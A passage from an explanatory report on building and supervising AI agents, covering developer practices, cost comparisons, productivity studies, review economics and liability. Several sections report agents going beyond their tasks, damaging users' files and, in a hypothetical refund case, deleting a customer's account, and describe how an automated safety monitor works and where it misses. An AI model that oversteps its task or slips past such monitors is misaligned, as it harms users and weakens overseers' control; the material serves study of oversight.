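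Voting doesn't require a verifier, but software must be able to compare the answers, and the attempts must not share the same errors. Even when the majority answer is unreliable, disagreement can be a warning. If three attempts at a refund name different items, the harness can stop and send the request to an employee. This check will miss cases in which all three attempts make the same mistake.

Software can enforce a limit if code can check the proposed action against a rule, such as one based on the order's status or the amount. Limits also work for tasks such as writing a report or planning research, where no program can judge the result, but there they protect only against damage the agent might do while working. An agent with a small budget, no access to live data and a saved copy of every file can still write a bad report. Developers can limit the harm from such mistakes and make them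 reversible, but somebody who can judge the work has to find them.

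## What application developers build now and would build with reliable agents

Developers who deploy agents for customers or employees rely heavily on such limits, and most also decide the order of the steps themselves. They do so largely because they can't yet trust an agent to choose well, so more reliable agents would change what they build.

### What teams had in production in 2025

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 developers between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 20 teams and the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

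In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one system that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides only how to complete each step. This is a fixed workflow with agents inside its steps, although its makers call the whole system an agent. Only one team let an agent explore without a set path, in an isolated environment with strict automated checks.

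Similarly, in 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Teams also restrict what agents can access. One agent, for example, investigates faults and writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Speed is rarely the obstacle, since 66% of the systems can take minutes or longer to respond, and only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time.

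Technical performance, a category that includes reliability, robustness and scalability, was the top priority for 38% of developers, while only 17% chose compliance. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams give up some of what an agent could do to keep control of it.

They acknowledge that their sample has limits. Many participants came from the researchers' own networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They looked for systems that had reached users, so the study offers little evidence about projects that failed. Some questions got few answers. Only 31 developers said how they check results, so the true share who rely on people, reported as 74%, could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are more than a year old, and developers may have loosened their limits on agents since.

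Developers don't seem to have loosened their controls on agents much where mistakes have serious consequences. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) looked at banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers in November. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, but people remain responsible for the final analysis. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations of the electricity grid, and engineers review the results and make the decisions. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves.

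### Who writes what at Lyft

*How Lyft Built a Self-Serve AI Agent Platform for Customer Support* (Sharma, 2026) is an insider's account of how the ride-hailing company divides the work of building agents. It appeared on the blog of LangChain, which sells the tools Lyft used. Until recently, support specialists explained how to handle a type of complaint, and machine-learning engineers turned the explanation into prompts and tool settings. Each agent took weeks of exchanges between the two groups.

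A specialist or product manager can now create a simple agent, such as one for drivers' tax questions, by writing a prompt and a short configuration file. A routing agent sends each customer to the right specialised agent. Engineers supply the tools, the saved state and the safety checks, which run on every turn before the model starts to reason. They still build difficult agents by hand, such as the one for damage claims, which has to examine photographs and look for fraud. According to Lorica, engineers also review the specialists' prompts before release, and data scientists run the evaluations.

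The prompts were harder to get right than the platform, which Sharma's team had expected to be the hard part. The specialists knew their subject but left gaps. A prompt might cover what to do when a driver disputes a fare, but not when the driver changes the subject halfway through. Other prompts left out which questions were out of scope, so the agent tried to answer questions it had no tools for. Sharma's advice is to "treat prompts like product specs, not code comments", and Lyft now requires every prompt to define the agent's role, goal, scope, steps and style, with an instruction for each branch and an ending for each phase. In May 2026 it was also building software to search prompts for contradictions and dead ends.

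A Lyft prompt therefore looks a lot like a fixed workflow written in English. The branches are in prose instead of code, so a support specialist can edit them and the model can depart from them if a customer does something unexpected. Nick Ung, a colleague of Sharma's, told Lorica that overly scripted workflows stop agents from handling situations that developers didn't foresee, so a prompt can still have too many branches. Lyft sends fraud and safety cases to people but doesn't prescribe every step for other cases. A more reliable model would probably need less scripting.

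Sharma reports that building an agent now takes about two weeks, down from six months, and that the share of requests the AI resolves is up by 16%. These are company figures, and the first compares the earliest driver agent with simple agents on a finished platform. Lyft also announced an 87% cut in average resolution time, which has been widely repeated. Anthropic's *Lyft reduces customer support time by 87% with Claude* gives the same figure, but Anthropic supplies the model, so its page is not independent confirmation. An average can also fall sharply because the easiest requests now take seconds, even if the hard ones take as long as before.

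### The work around the agent

The agent itself is often a small part of the job. Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia, began with one internal support bot. According to Grab's *From one support bot to a framework*, writing the agent loop took an afternoon, while setting up login, passwords and keys, databases, logging and health checks took two weeks. When an answer was wrong, engineers had to search three logs to find out why. Grab put the common parts into a template, which cut the two weeks to about an hour. More than 500 services now run on the resulting framework.

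Toyota had a similar experience, according to *Production is the New Prototype*, the consultancy 8th Light's notes from a LangChain conference. Before Toyota built a shared platform, each team was making much the same chatbot, which took six engineers six months. Afterwards it took one engineer four days. If the figures are right and the chatbots were comparable, that cut engineers' time by more than 99%.

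A more reliable model would do little to shorten these two weeks or six months directly, because most of the work lay outside the agent's decisions. Much of the work also came before the agent was in use. Lorica reports that the football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years merging customer records and replacing old systems before it launched a support agent. Even an agent that always reasons correctly can still refund the wrong person if two customers share a record.

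### What would change in each part of an application

The table shows what the developer could remove, and what would remain, if the shop's agent became reliable enough to handle ordinary refund requests without anyone checking each one. It is a forecast, although much of what the third and fourth columns describe already exists at companies such as Lyft and Grab.

| Part of the application | What shrinks | What stays | What grows |
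|---|---|---|---|
| Control flow | The sorting step and the code for its branches | The agent loop and its limits | The written policy |
| Exceptions | Requests that fail only because they have no branch | Cases the policy doesn't settle | Rules for passing a case to an employee |
| Integrations | Code that carries data from one step to the next | The order database and the payment service | Tools with clear descriptions and error messages |
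| Interface | Menus for unusual requests | The confirmation button and a quick form for simple returns | A record of what the agent did |
| Data and permissions | Very little | The login, the limit to one customer's orders, the spending cap | Permissions for each new tool |
| Tests | Tests of the seven paths | Tests of the tools | Acceptance tests of the outcome |
| Operation | Repairs to broken branches | Logs and alerts | Retesting after every change |

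**Control flow and exceptions.** The fixed workflow had no branch for the customer who wanted the better of a return and an exchange. A reliable agent would serve her without the developer having to write a branch for her request or for later exceptions like it. But if a lamp arrives broken and the customer has already used up her one return, the policy gives no sensible answer, because nobody at the shop has decided what it should be. A better agent can recognise the gap and ask an employee, but it can't know what the owner would want. Each such case requires either a new sentence in the policy or a new entry on the list of cases the agent passes to an employee. The policy therefore grows as the code shrinks, and the person who writes it needs to understand refunds more than programming.

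**Integrations.** Tools become the part of the program that developers design most carefully, because an agent can use them in combinations nobody planned. Even a good agent would have to guess the cause of "error 409", so a more useful message is "this order has already had its one return", which the agent can explain to the customer. Developers can also move work into the tools, for example by having one tool return the savings from both options so that the agent doesn't have to do the arithmetic. Older systems may be the main constraint. Several teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had to leave out functions or narrow an agent's use because of existing software and its security rules.

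**Interface.** A customer returning one bottle can tick the item and press a button faster than they can type a message, so they may never want to talk to an agent, however reliable it is. Conversation is better when a request doesn't fit a form or the user doesn't know where the information is. Trane Technologies connected an agent to live data from heating and cooling equipment so that technicians could ask about faults in ordinary language. Lorica reports that this cut a 20-minute diagnosis to about 20 seconds in the company's own benchmark. The developer would probably keep the form for common cases and add a text box next to it.

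**Data and permissions.** Reliable agents would save developers the least work here. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of the systems retrieved confidential data. Permissions protect this data from the agent's mistakes, but also from stolen passwords, badly written policies and messages that trick the agent. An agent that does more kinds of work also needs more access, so the developer has more permissions to manage. Lorica's rule is to limit what agents can do, but not necessarily how they reason.

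**Tests.** The seven paths of the fixed workflow no longer exist, so the developer has to test what must be true at the end of any path. For the refund agent, this could mean that no order has two returns, that each refund equals the price paid, and that the customer saw the amount before agreeing. The third test needs the log as well as the database. AI Engineer's conference profile of Akshay Sharma describes a similar approach at Lyft. Sharma prefers pass-or-fail questions, such as whether the agent explained a policy correctly, to general scores for helpfulness. When another model grades the agent, experts first label a sample so that the team can measure how often the grader is wrong.

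Few developers seem to test this way yet. Three quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no set of tasks with expected results, and relied instead on users' feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined the code of agent projects and found mostly ordinary regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken what worked before. The projects were much less systematic in testing whether agents overstep a boundary, follow instructions hidden in a web page or misuse tools over several steps.

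Agents can write some of these tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared about 180,000 test files written by agents with 25,000 written by people. The agents covered a wider range of unusual cases, scoring 0.62 for variety against 0.32. But 11.6% of their assertions (the statements of what should be true) were ambiguous or unclassifiable, compared with 1.5% of people's. Their tests were also more likely to pass on one run and fail on the next. This suggests that agents could propose cases while people decide the right results. For example, an agent might propose a case the shop's owner may not have considered, such as a customer returning half of a set, but only the owner can decide what the customer should get back.

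**Operation.** An agent can get worse without any change to the application's code if the provider changes the model or customers start asking for different things. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), a report on a panel about running agents, highlights silent failures, in which the agent produces wrong results without crashing. At Lyft, a new agent first serves 5% to 10% of customers while a model grades a sample of its conversations. The system alerts an engineer if the error rate passes 5% or if more than 5% of responses take over ten seconds.

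Even a model upgrade can break an application. Pan and colleagues describe a team that kept running older models next to newer ones because it had fitted its prompts and tests to the older models' behaviour. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) tried 14 ways to reduce retesting by choosing a fifth of the tasks from ten benchmarks. Picking tasks from different categories was the best way to estimate the success rate, with the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks. No method was best at both estimating the rate and finding failures early. A sample may be enough to show that an upgrade hasn't made the refund agent much worse, but not to support a claim about rare failures.

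### Whether fixed code would disappear

If an agent can follow a written policy, a developer might not need fixed code for the process. Fixed code fails on cases nobody foresaw, and it takes work to maintain. If the shop decides to allow two returns per order, someone has to find and change every branch that assumes one. With an agent, they would only have to write a new sentence in its policy. Each branch a developer adds also serves fewer customers than the last, so many branches cost more to write than they save.

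However, even a perfect agent has to reason its way to the same answer every time it repeats a task. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) notes that an agent that performs a task of *N* steps *M* times makes about *M* × *N* model calls, while a program that a model wrote once makes none when it runs. Code is also much faster, as García-Carrasco and colleagues showed with their compiled workflows. Anthropic sells a mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that is 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, but it would close only a small part of the speed gap.

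A rough calculation shows how much money is involved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's price for the model as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Assume that 90% of an agent's tokens are input, because it keeps rereading its context. A million tokens then cost

0.9 × $8 + 0.1 × $40 = $11.20.

*Progressive Crystallization* gives typical token counts for investigating technical incidents: 10,000 to 50,000 for a run that agents direct, 1,000 to 5,000 for a fixed workflow that calls a model at certain steps, and none for plain code. Suppose that refunds need the midpoints of these ranges, and that the shop gets 1,000 requests a day, of which 900 are routine:

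| Arrangement | Tokens per day | Cost of the model per year |
|---|---|---|
| The agent handles every request | 30 million | $122,600 |
| A model sorts every message, code handles 900 requests and the agent handles 100 | 6 million | $24,500 |
| Customers use a form for 900 requests, and the agent handles 100 | 3 million | $12,300 |

If a developer spends $5,000 worth of time on code for routine refunds, and the agent would otherwise cost $0.336 per refund, the code pays for itself after about 14,900 refunds. The shop reaches that number in 17 days. A small shop with ten routine refunds a day would need four years, so it would do better to leave everything to the agent.

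The result depends heavily on the model. Mowshowitz doesn't expect Fable 5.2 to be noticeably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and a shop would hardly need Anthropic's strongest model for refunds. Kumar and colleagues' agent cost $1.66 per hundred tasks. At that rate, 1,000 requests a day cost about $6,100 a year, and the same code takes 11 months to pay off. With either model, the agent costs much less than a person. An employee who earns $20 an hour and spends five minutes on a request costs $1.67 per request, five times as much as the agent with Fable 5.2. Teams that automate experts' work likewise told Pan and colleagues that they considered the cost of running a model negligible.

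Falling prices therefore make an agent more competitive with code, but they also make the code cheaper, because an agent can write it. *Compiled AI* (2026) proposes a strict version of this, in which the model writes the program once and the program has to pass checks for security, syntax, execution and accuracy before anyone uses it. After that, the program determines what happens next, although a single step may still call a model, for instance to read a message. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) instead trains a small model on the procedure, for a hundredth of the cost according to its title. The shop would then have to retrain the model whenever its policy changed. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed avoided training their own models, partly because they would have to repeat the training with each new version.

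Developers would probably write much less branch code by hand, while the amount of code in use would stay the same or grow. Agents would handle new and rare requests and turn the frequent ones into programs, as *Progressive Crystallization* describes. This would create a new maintenance problem for the shop, because its rule would exist in both the written policy and the program. If the owner changed the policy and nobody regenerated the program, the program would apply the old rule to ordinary requests while the agent applied the new one to unusual requests. Running the same acceptance tests on the agent and the program would reveal the difference.

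### How much faster developers work with agents

Programming agents already do part of a developer's job, so their effect on developers is early evidence of how the work might change. In METR's first experiment, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They believed AI made them faster, and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

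*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from their own projects. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. METR (2026) estimates that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment were now 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and that the 47 new developers were 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower).

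Neither result rules out zero gain, but the true gain is probably larger, because the experiment missed the people and tasks AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks, and one avoided anything that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have put others off. Some participants also worked on a second task while an agent worked on the first, which made it hard to measure how long either took. METR now considers the data very weak evidence of how large the gain is.

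Asking people directly produces much higher numbers. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The figures differ partly because people take on new tasks when those tasks take less time. For example, a researcher may spend an hour building an interactive chart that would once have taken a week, although nobody needed it much. Both figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked into seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase. It could check the public work of only two, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

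The latest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), compares two AI models rather than AI with no AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had only one task, and software could measure the result, so the gain may be smaller where success is harder to define. Still, it suggests that the difference between two generations of models now matters more than the whole effect that METR could detect in 2025.

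### From writing to specifying and checking

Developers produce far more code with agents, but the value of their work hasn't grown nearly as much. METR's *Notes* cites a report by Anthropic that the company's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive, a large gain but well short of eightfold. The same page summarises a study in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests, so someone still has to review passing changes to find the ones to reject.

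Reliability now matters more than speed, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a feature used to take a developer ten hours: two to decide what it should do, five to write it and three to check it. If an agent writes the code instantly, five hours remain, and the developer is twice as fast. A faster agent can't improve on this, but a more reliable one can. If it cuts checking from three hours to half an hour, 2.5 hours remain, and the developer is four times as fast. But if the agent's code is so hard to trust that checking it takes ten hours, the feature takes twelve, and the developer is slower than before. METR's early 2025 experiment also found that developers were slower with AI, though it didn't establish that checking was the cause.

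The two hours of deciding would then be most of the job, and could easily grow. Developers who write the code themselves can settle small questions as they go, such as what happens to the shipping fee when a customer returns half an order, but those who hand the work to an agent have to answer these questions beforehand or let the agent answer them and catch its bad answers. METR's poor opinion of the AI-designed evaluations in its November update suggests that agents can't yet design the checks either. But acceptance tests for refunds are easier to write than evaluations of AI systems, so agents may manage them well before they can design good evaluations.

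## What people would still supervise

Developers can test an agent before release, but it keeps making new decisions in use, so someone has to choose how closely people should watch it. As an agent becomes more reliable, its supervisors have less to correct, but the remaining failures are harder for them to notice.

### Five forms of supervision

People can approve each action, approve a plan, review every result, check a sample of finished runs, or step in when an alarm goes off. For the shop's refund agent, that could mean the following:

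| Form of supervision | What an employee does | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Confirms every refund and exchange before it happens | Any bad action the employee recognises |
| Approving a plan | Reads the agent's plan for a request before the agent starts | A bad plan, but not a departure from a good one |
| Reviewing results | Reads each finished case while the refund is on hold | Damage that the shop can still reverse |
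| Sampling finished runs | Checks 20 of the day's 1,000 cases | A repeat of the failure, but not the failure itself |
| Stepping in on an alarm | Takes over when software flags a run | Damage that would happen after the alarm |

People who review an agent's actions can correct them as well as approve or reject them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask the user to confirm an action or return control to the user, who can then change the details or add information. The second option helps when the agent has chosen the right tool but the wrong item, because a plain refusal wouldn't identify the mistake.

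The employee also has to check whether the agent did more than the customer asked. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software developers described agents that stayed within their permissions but went beyond the task.

Sampling measures how well the agent is doing, and it works best when failures are common. An employee who checks 20 cases a day finds about one failure a day if 5% of cases go wrong, but only one every 50 days if 0.1% do.

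Most people combine several forms of supervision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers set limits beforehand, work out plans with the agent, watch it in real time and review its work afterwards. Much of their supervision therefore happens before anything goes wrong.

### When review pays

Suppose a run fails with probability *q*, a failure costs *L* on average, a review costs *c*, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of the failures. Reviewing a run then prevents an average loss of *qdL*, so it pays if

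*c* < *qdL*.

If a failure costs $500, a review costs $4 (12 minutes at $20 an hour) and the reviewer catches 80% of failures, each review prevents an average of $400 × *q* in losses, where *q* is the share of runs that fail. Review therefore saves money when more than 1% of runs fail. At a failure rate of 5%, each $4 review prevents an average of $20 in losses, but at 0.5% it prevents only $2.

The rule doesn't account for delays or for good results that the reviewer rejects by mistake, both of which make review less worthwhile. Some laws require human oversight regardless of the calculation's result.

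A rare but large loss can change the answer. Suppose ordinary failures have fallen to 0.5%, but one run in 10,000 also causes a loss of $100,000, perhaps because the agent sends out customers' records. Reviewing for this failure is worth another

0.0001 × 0.8 × $100,000 = $8

per run. The total is now $10, so review pays again although the failure rate has hardly changed. But this assumes that the reviewer catches 80% of these large failures too. At 10%, they add only $1 and review no longer pays.

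The shop is also unlikely to know that the rate is one in 10,000, since ruling out a higher rate takes about 30,000 test runs. It would do better to set the agent's permissions so that the loss can't happen. Where that isn't possible, a small company may want to review every run even if the reviews cost more on average than they save, because it might not survive a single $100,000 loss.

### Reviewing only the riskiest runs

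If software can identify which runs are likely to fail, people can review those and leave the rest. *CURA* (2026) presents an alarm system for agents that operate ordinary computer programs. One agent succeeded in 80.3% of its runs. The 20% of runs that the system ranked riskiest contained 52% of the failures, compared with about 20% expected in a random sample of the same size.

The savings depend on the cost of a failure. If it is $30, with reviews still costing $4 and catching 80% of failures, the result is:

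| Runs reviewed | Share of all failures they contain | Net saving per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% | 34% | $121 |
| Riskiest 20% | 52% | $166 |
| Riskiest 30% | 68% | $202 |
| All | 100% | $73 |

Reviewing every run saves less money than reviewing only the riskiest 30%, because only about 9% of the other 70% fail, and checking them costs more than the failures it would prevent. If each failure cost $500, the shop should review every run of this agent, however good the risk ranking was.

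The ranking needs a signal that separates good runs from bad ones, and many models' stated confidence doesn't do this well. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) warns that accepting high-confidence results without review is dangerous if the agent is poorly calibrated. The probabilities a model assigns to its own tokens aren't an easy substitute. In one test in *CURA*, these probabilities predicted failure only to the extent that they reflected the length of the run.

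Raising accurate alarms during a run is harder than ranking runs afterwards. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested several measures of uncertainty on long research tasks and found them of limited use for predicting failure early. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, so low confidence halfway through may have little to do with the final answer. Still, in *CURA*, intervening on an alarm turned 23 of 70 failed runs into successes. Giving every run a stronger planner rescued the same number, but intervening on alarms rescued six runs that the planner did not.

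### Why rare failures are hard to catch

The review rule treats *d*, the share of failures a reviewer catches, as fixed, but *d* tends to fall as failures become rarer. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in factories and aircraft. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

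Operators can also lose their skills after years of only watching, and they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had learned the work by hand, which later generations would not have done. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

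*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a well-known visual search experiment in which people looked for a target in a series of images. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that people can see rare targets just as well but want more evidence before they report one. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, so expertise doesn't remove it.

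Studies of people who supervise agents suggest a similar pattern, although judging a refund or a piece of code is different from searching an image. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes that agents proposed to open-source software. Between the earliest and the latest tenth of their reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

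Approval of the agents' changes may have risen because the agents improved, since all of them received updates during the seven months of the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality. But reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less, which suggests they were looking less closely. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

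Other reviewers check the work but check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents. They tested the code and looked at its output, but left out the one check that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they found a much larger share of the defects on some tasks than on others. A supervisor's confidence is therefore a poor measure of *d*.

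Badly designed approval requests also weaken supervision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review had contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script can look routine, but a user who approves it is approving everything the script does.

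Asking people to approve more actions can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires as requests pile up. Beyond a certain point, each additional request let more dangerous actions through, because the reviewer had less attention left for the requests that mattered. This result follows from how Turan modelled fatigue, and nobody has yet measured where that point lies for real reviewers.

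### How users approve and interrupt agents

Anthropic has published the most detailed data on what users of an agent do. By default, Claude Code used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

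Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That fits the data, but a user who has turned off approvals can correct the agent only by interrupting it. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions users missed.

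The agent also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it requested approval for an action. Users can use these questions to decide what to check, but the questions help only if the agent asks them at the right moments, and Anthropic did not establish that it does.

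Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as an email to a customer. If that is right, people could concentrate on supervising those few actions. However, a Claude model made these classifications from single tool calls, without seeing the whole run. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and the data ends in early 2026.

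Newer figures suggest that people look more closely at plans than at single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. Plans probably also give people more to disagree with, which would explain part of the gap.

Anthropic also ran a direct test, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on code and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. They might have been more careful with their own projects.

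### What companies plan to allow

Two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat suggest that many companies became more cautious in the summer of 2026 (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Among respondents with autonomous agents, the share that let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated test results alone, or were building towards this within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

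The respondents were self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members, so the results may not hold for companies in general. Each survey also had a different group, and August's group of 140 included more people with the final say over AI purchases. The share still fell among those people alone, from 88% to 61%, but the surveys don't establish why.

One possible reason is that tests miss failures. Of the respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% reported that, at least once in the past 12 months, an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. This is compatible with a low failure rate, because an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a year with 10,000 requests. But it does show that passing the tests is weak grounds for removing every other check.

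Keeping human approval is not necessarily safer. If employees approve changes the way Anthropic's testers approved commands, they will let most bad changes through.

### Automated monitors

Companies increasingly use a model to monitor the agent, because software doesn't get tired. In Claude Code's auto mode, the default for many users since August 2026, a monitor checks risky kinds of action before the agent takes them. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user.

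Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version of such a monitor. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't sway it towards a bad decision. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower step reasons about the flagged ones. Together they blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

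When dangerous actions are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real ones. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, this monitor blocks about eight of them and 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks are mistakes. A person asked to review every block would soon start ignoring them. Letting the agent try another way first avoids most of these interruptions.

In the test with the 1,053 dangerous commands, a later version of the monitor blocked 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had let through. Adding a person to the monitor would therefore have caught another 0.6% of the dangerous commands. If a person spends five seconds on a prompt (about three cents at $20 an hour) and a dangerous command costs $500, the review rule gives

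$0.028 < *q* × 0.0057 × $500,

so the extra look pays only if more than about 1% of commands are dangerous. This estimate depends on just six cases, and on testers who had little at stake.

Results from actual use are less clear. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when it runs longer without interruption, but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

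A monitor can also become less effective without any change to its code, because recent models are harder to monitor than earlier ones. Like other verifiers, it needs retesting whenever the model changes.

### More autonomy needs more reliability

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. An inconsistent suggestion from a programming assistant is a nuisance if a person reviews it before it takes effect, but the same inconsistency is a failure in a customer-service agent that acts alone. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

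An agent that works without a reviewer needs to be more reliable than one whose work is checked, and how much more depends on how many failures the reviewer catches. If an agent fails in 10% of runs and the reviewer catches 80% of the failures, 2% of runs end in an uncaught failure. An agent without a reviewer would have to fail in only 2% of runs to match this. But if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of failures, as Anthropic's testers did, 8.6% of runs end in an uncaught failure, and the agent needs to be almost as reliable as one that works alone. Developers should therefore measure how many failures reviewers catch before relying on review to justify using a less reliable agent.

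Supervision also needs people with the time and skill to do it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming the person who owns each important decision and listing what that person must establish before approving it. It also recommends calculating how many cases people will have to review, because a rule such as "review 2%" means little without that number. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that companies should rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their knowledge of the underlying work. Otherwise, reviewers may lose the judgement the job requires.

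The refund shop could do several of these things at once by having employees decide 20 ordinary requests a day before seeing what the agent would have done. At $1.67 per request, this would cost about $33 a day, keep the employees in practice, and give the shop independent decisions to compare with the agent's. The shop could mix in a few old cases with known errors to measure how many its employees catch. Seeing errors more often could also make employees less likely to miss them, although *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the tendency to miss rare targets has been hard to reduce. The shop should plant the errors in copies of old cases rather than in live ones, partly because Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone deliberately makes it fail more often.

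## Who is responsible for what an agent does

If an agent proposes a bad refund and an employee approves it, the customer could blame the employee, the shop, the company that built the agent or the company that trained the model. Courts divide the cost among them under rules that mostly predate language models and differ between countries.

### One mistake and four parties

Suppose the shop bought its refund agent from a software company, which built it on a large provider's model. A customer asks to return a $90 lamp. The agent instead returns a water bottle from the same order, which uses up her one return. While closing the request, it also deletes her account, including the family photos she had uploaded for a printed calendar. Any of the four parties could have prevented some of this:

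| Party | What it controls | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training | Test how often the model confuses similar items, and publish the result |
| Application developer | The tools and the harness | Leave out the tool that deletes accounts, or keep deleted data for a month |
| Deployer (the shop) | The policy, the permissions and the staff | Refuse the agent permission to delete, and hold refunds for an hour |
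| User (the customer) | The request and the confirmation | Read the confirmation screen |

The developer and the shop could have remedied the error most cheaply, since backups cost little, whereas no provider can sell a model that never confuses two items. The customer might have noticed the wrong item, but she could not have prevented the deletion.

Her legal claims also depend on whom she had a contract with and what kind of harm she suffered, not only on who could have prevented the mistake most cheaply. She bought the lamp from the shop, so she would normally claim the $90 from it under their contract. The shop can then try to recover the money from the developer, and the developer from the provider, each under its own contract. She could also sue any party for negligence if its carelessness caused her a foreseeable loss, but courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial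 losses to someone who had no dealings with the defendant. She could sue the agent's maker under product liability law without having a contract or proving carelessness, but only for certain kinds of harm.

### What an agent says and agrees to

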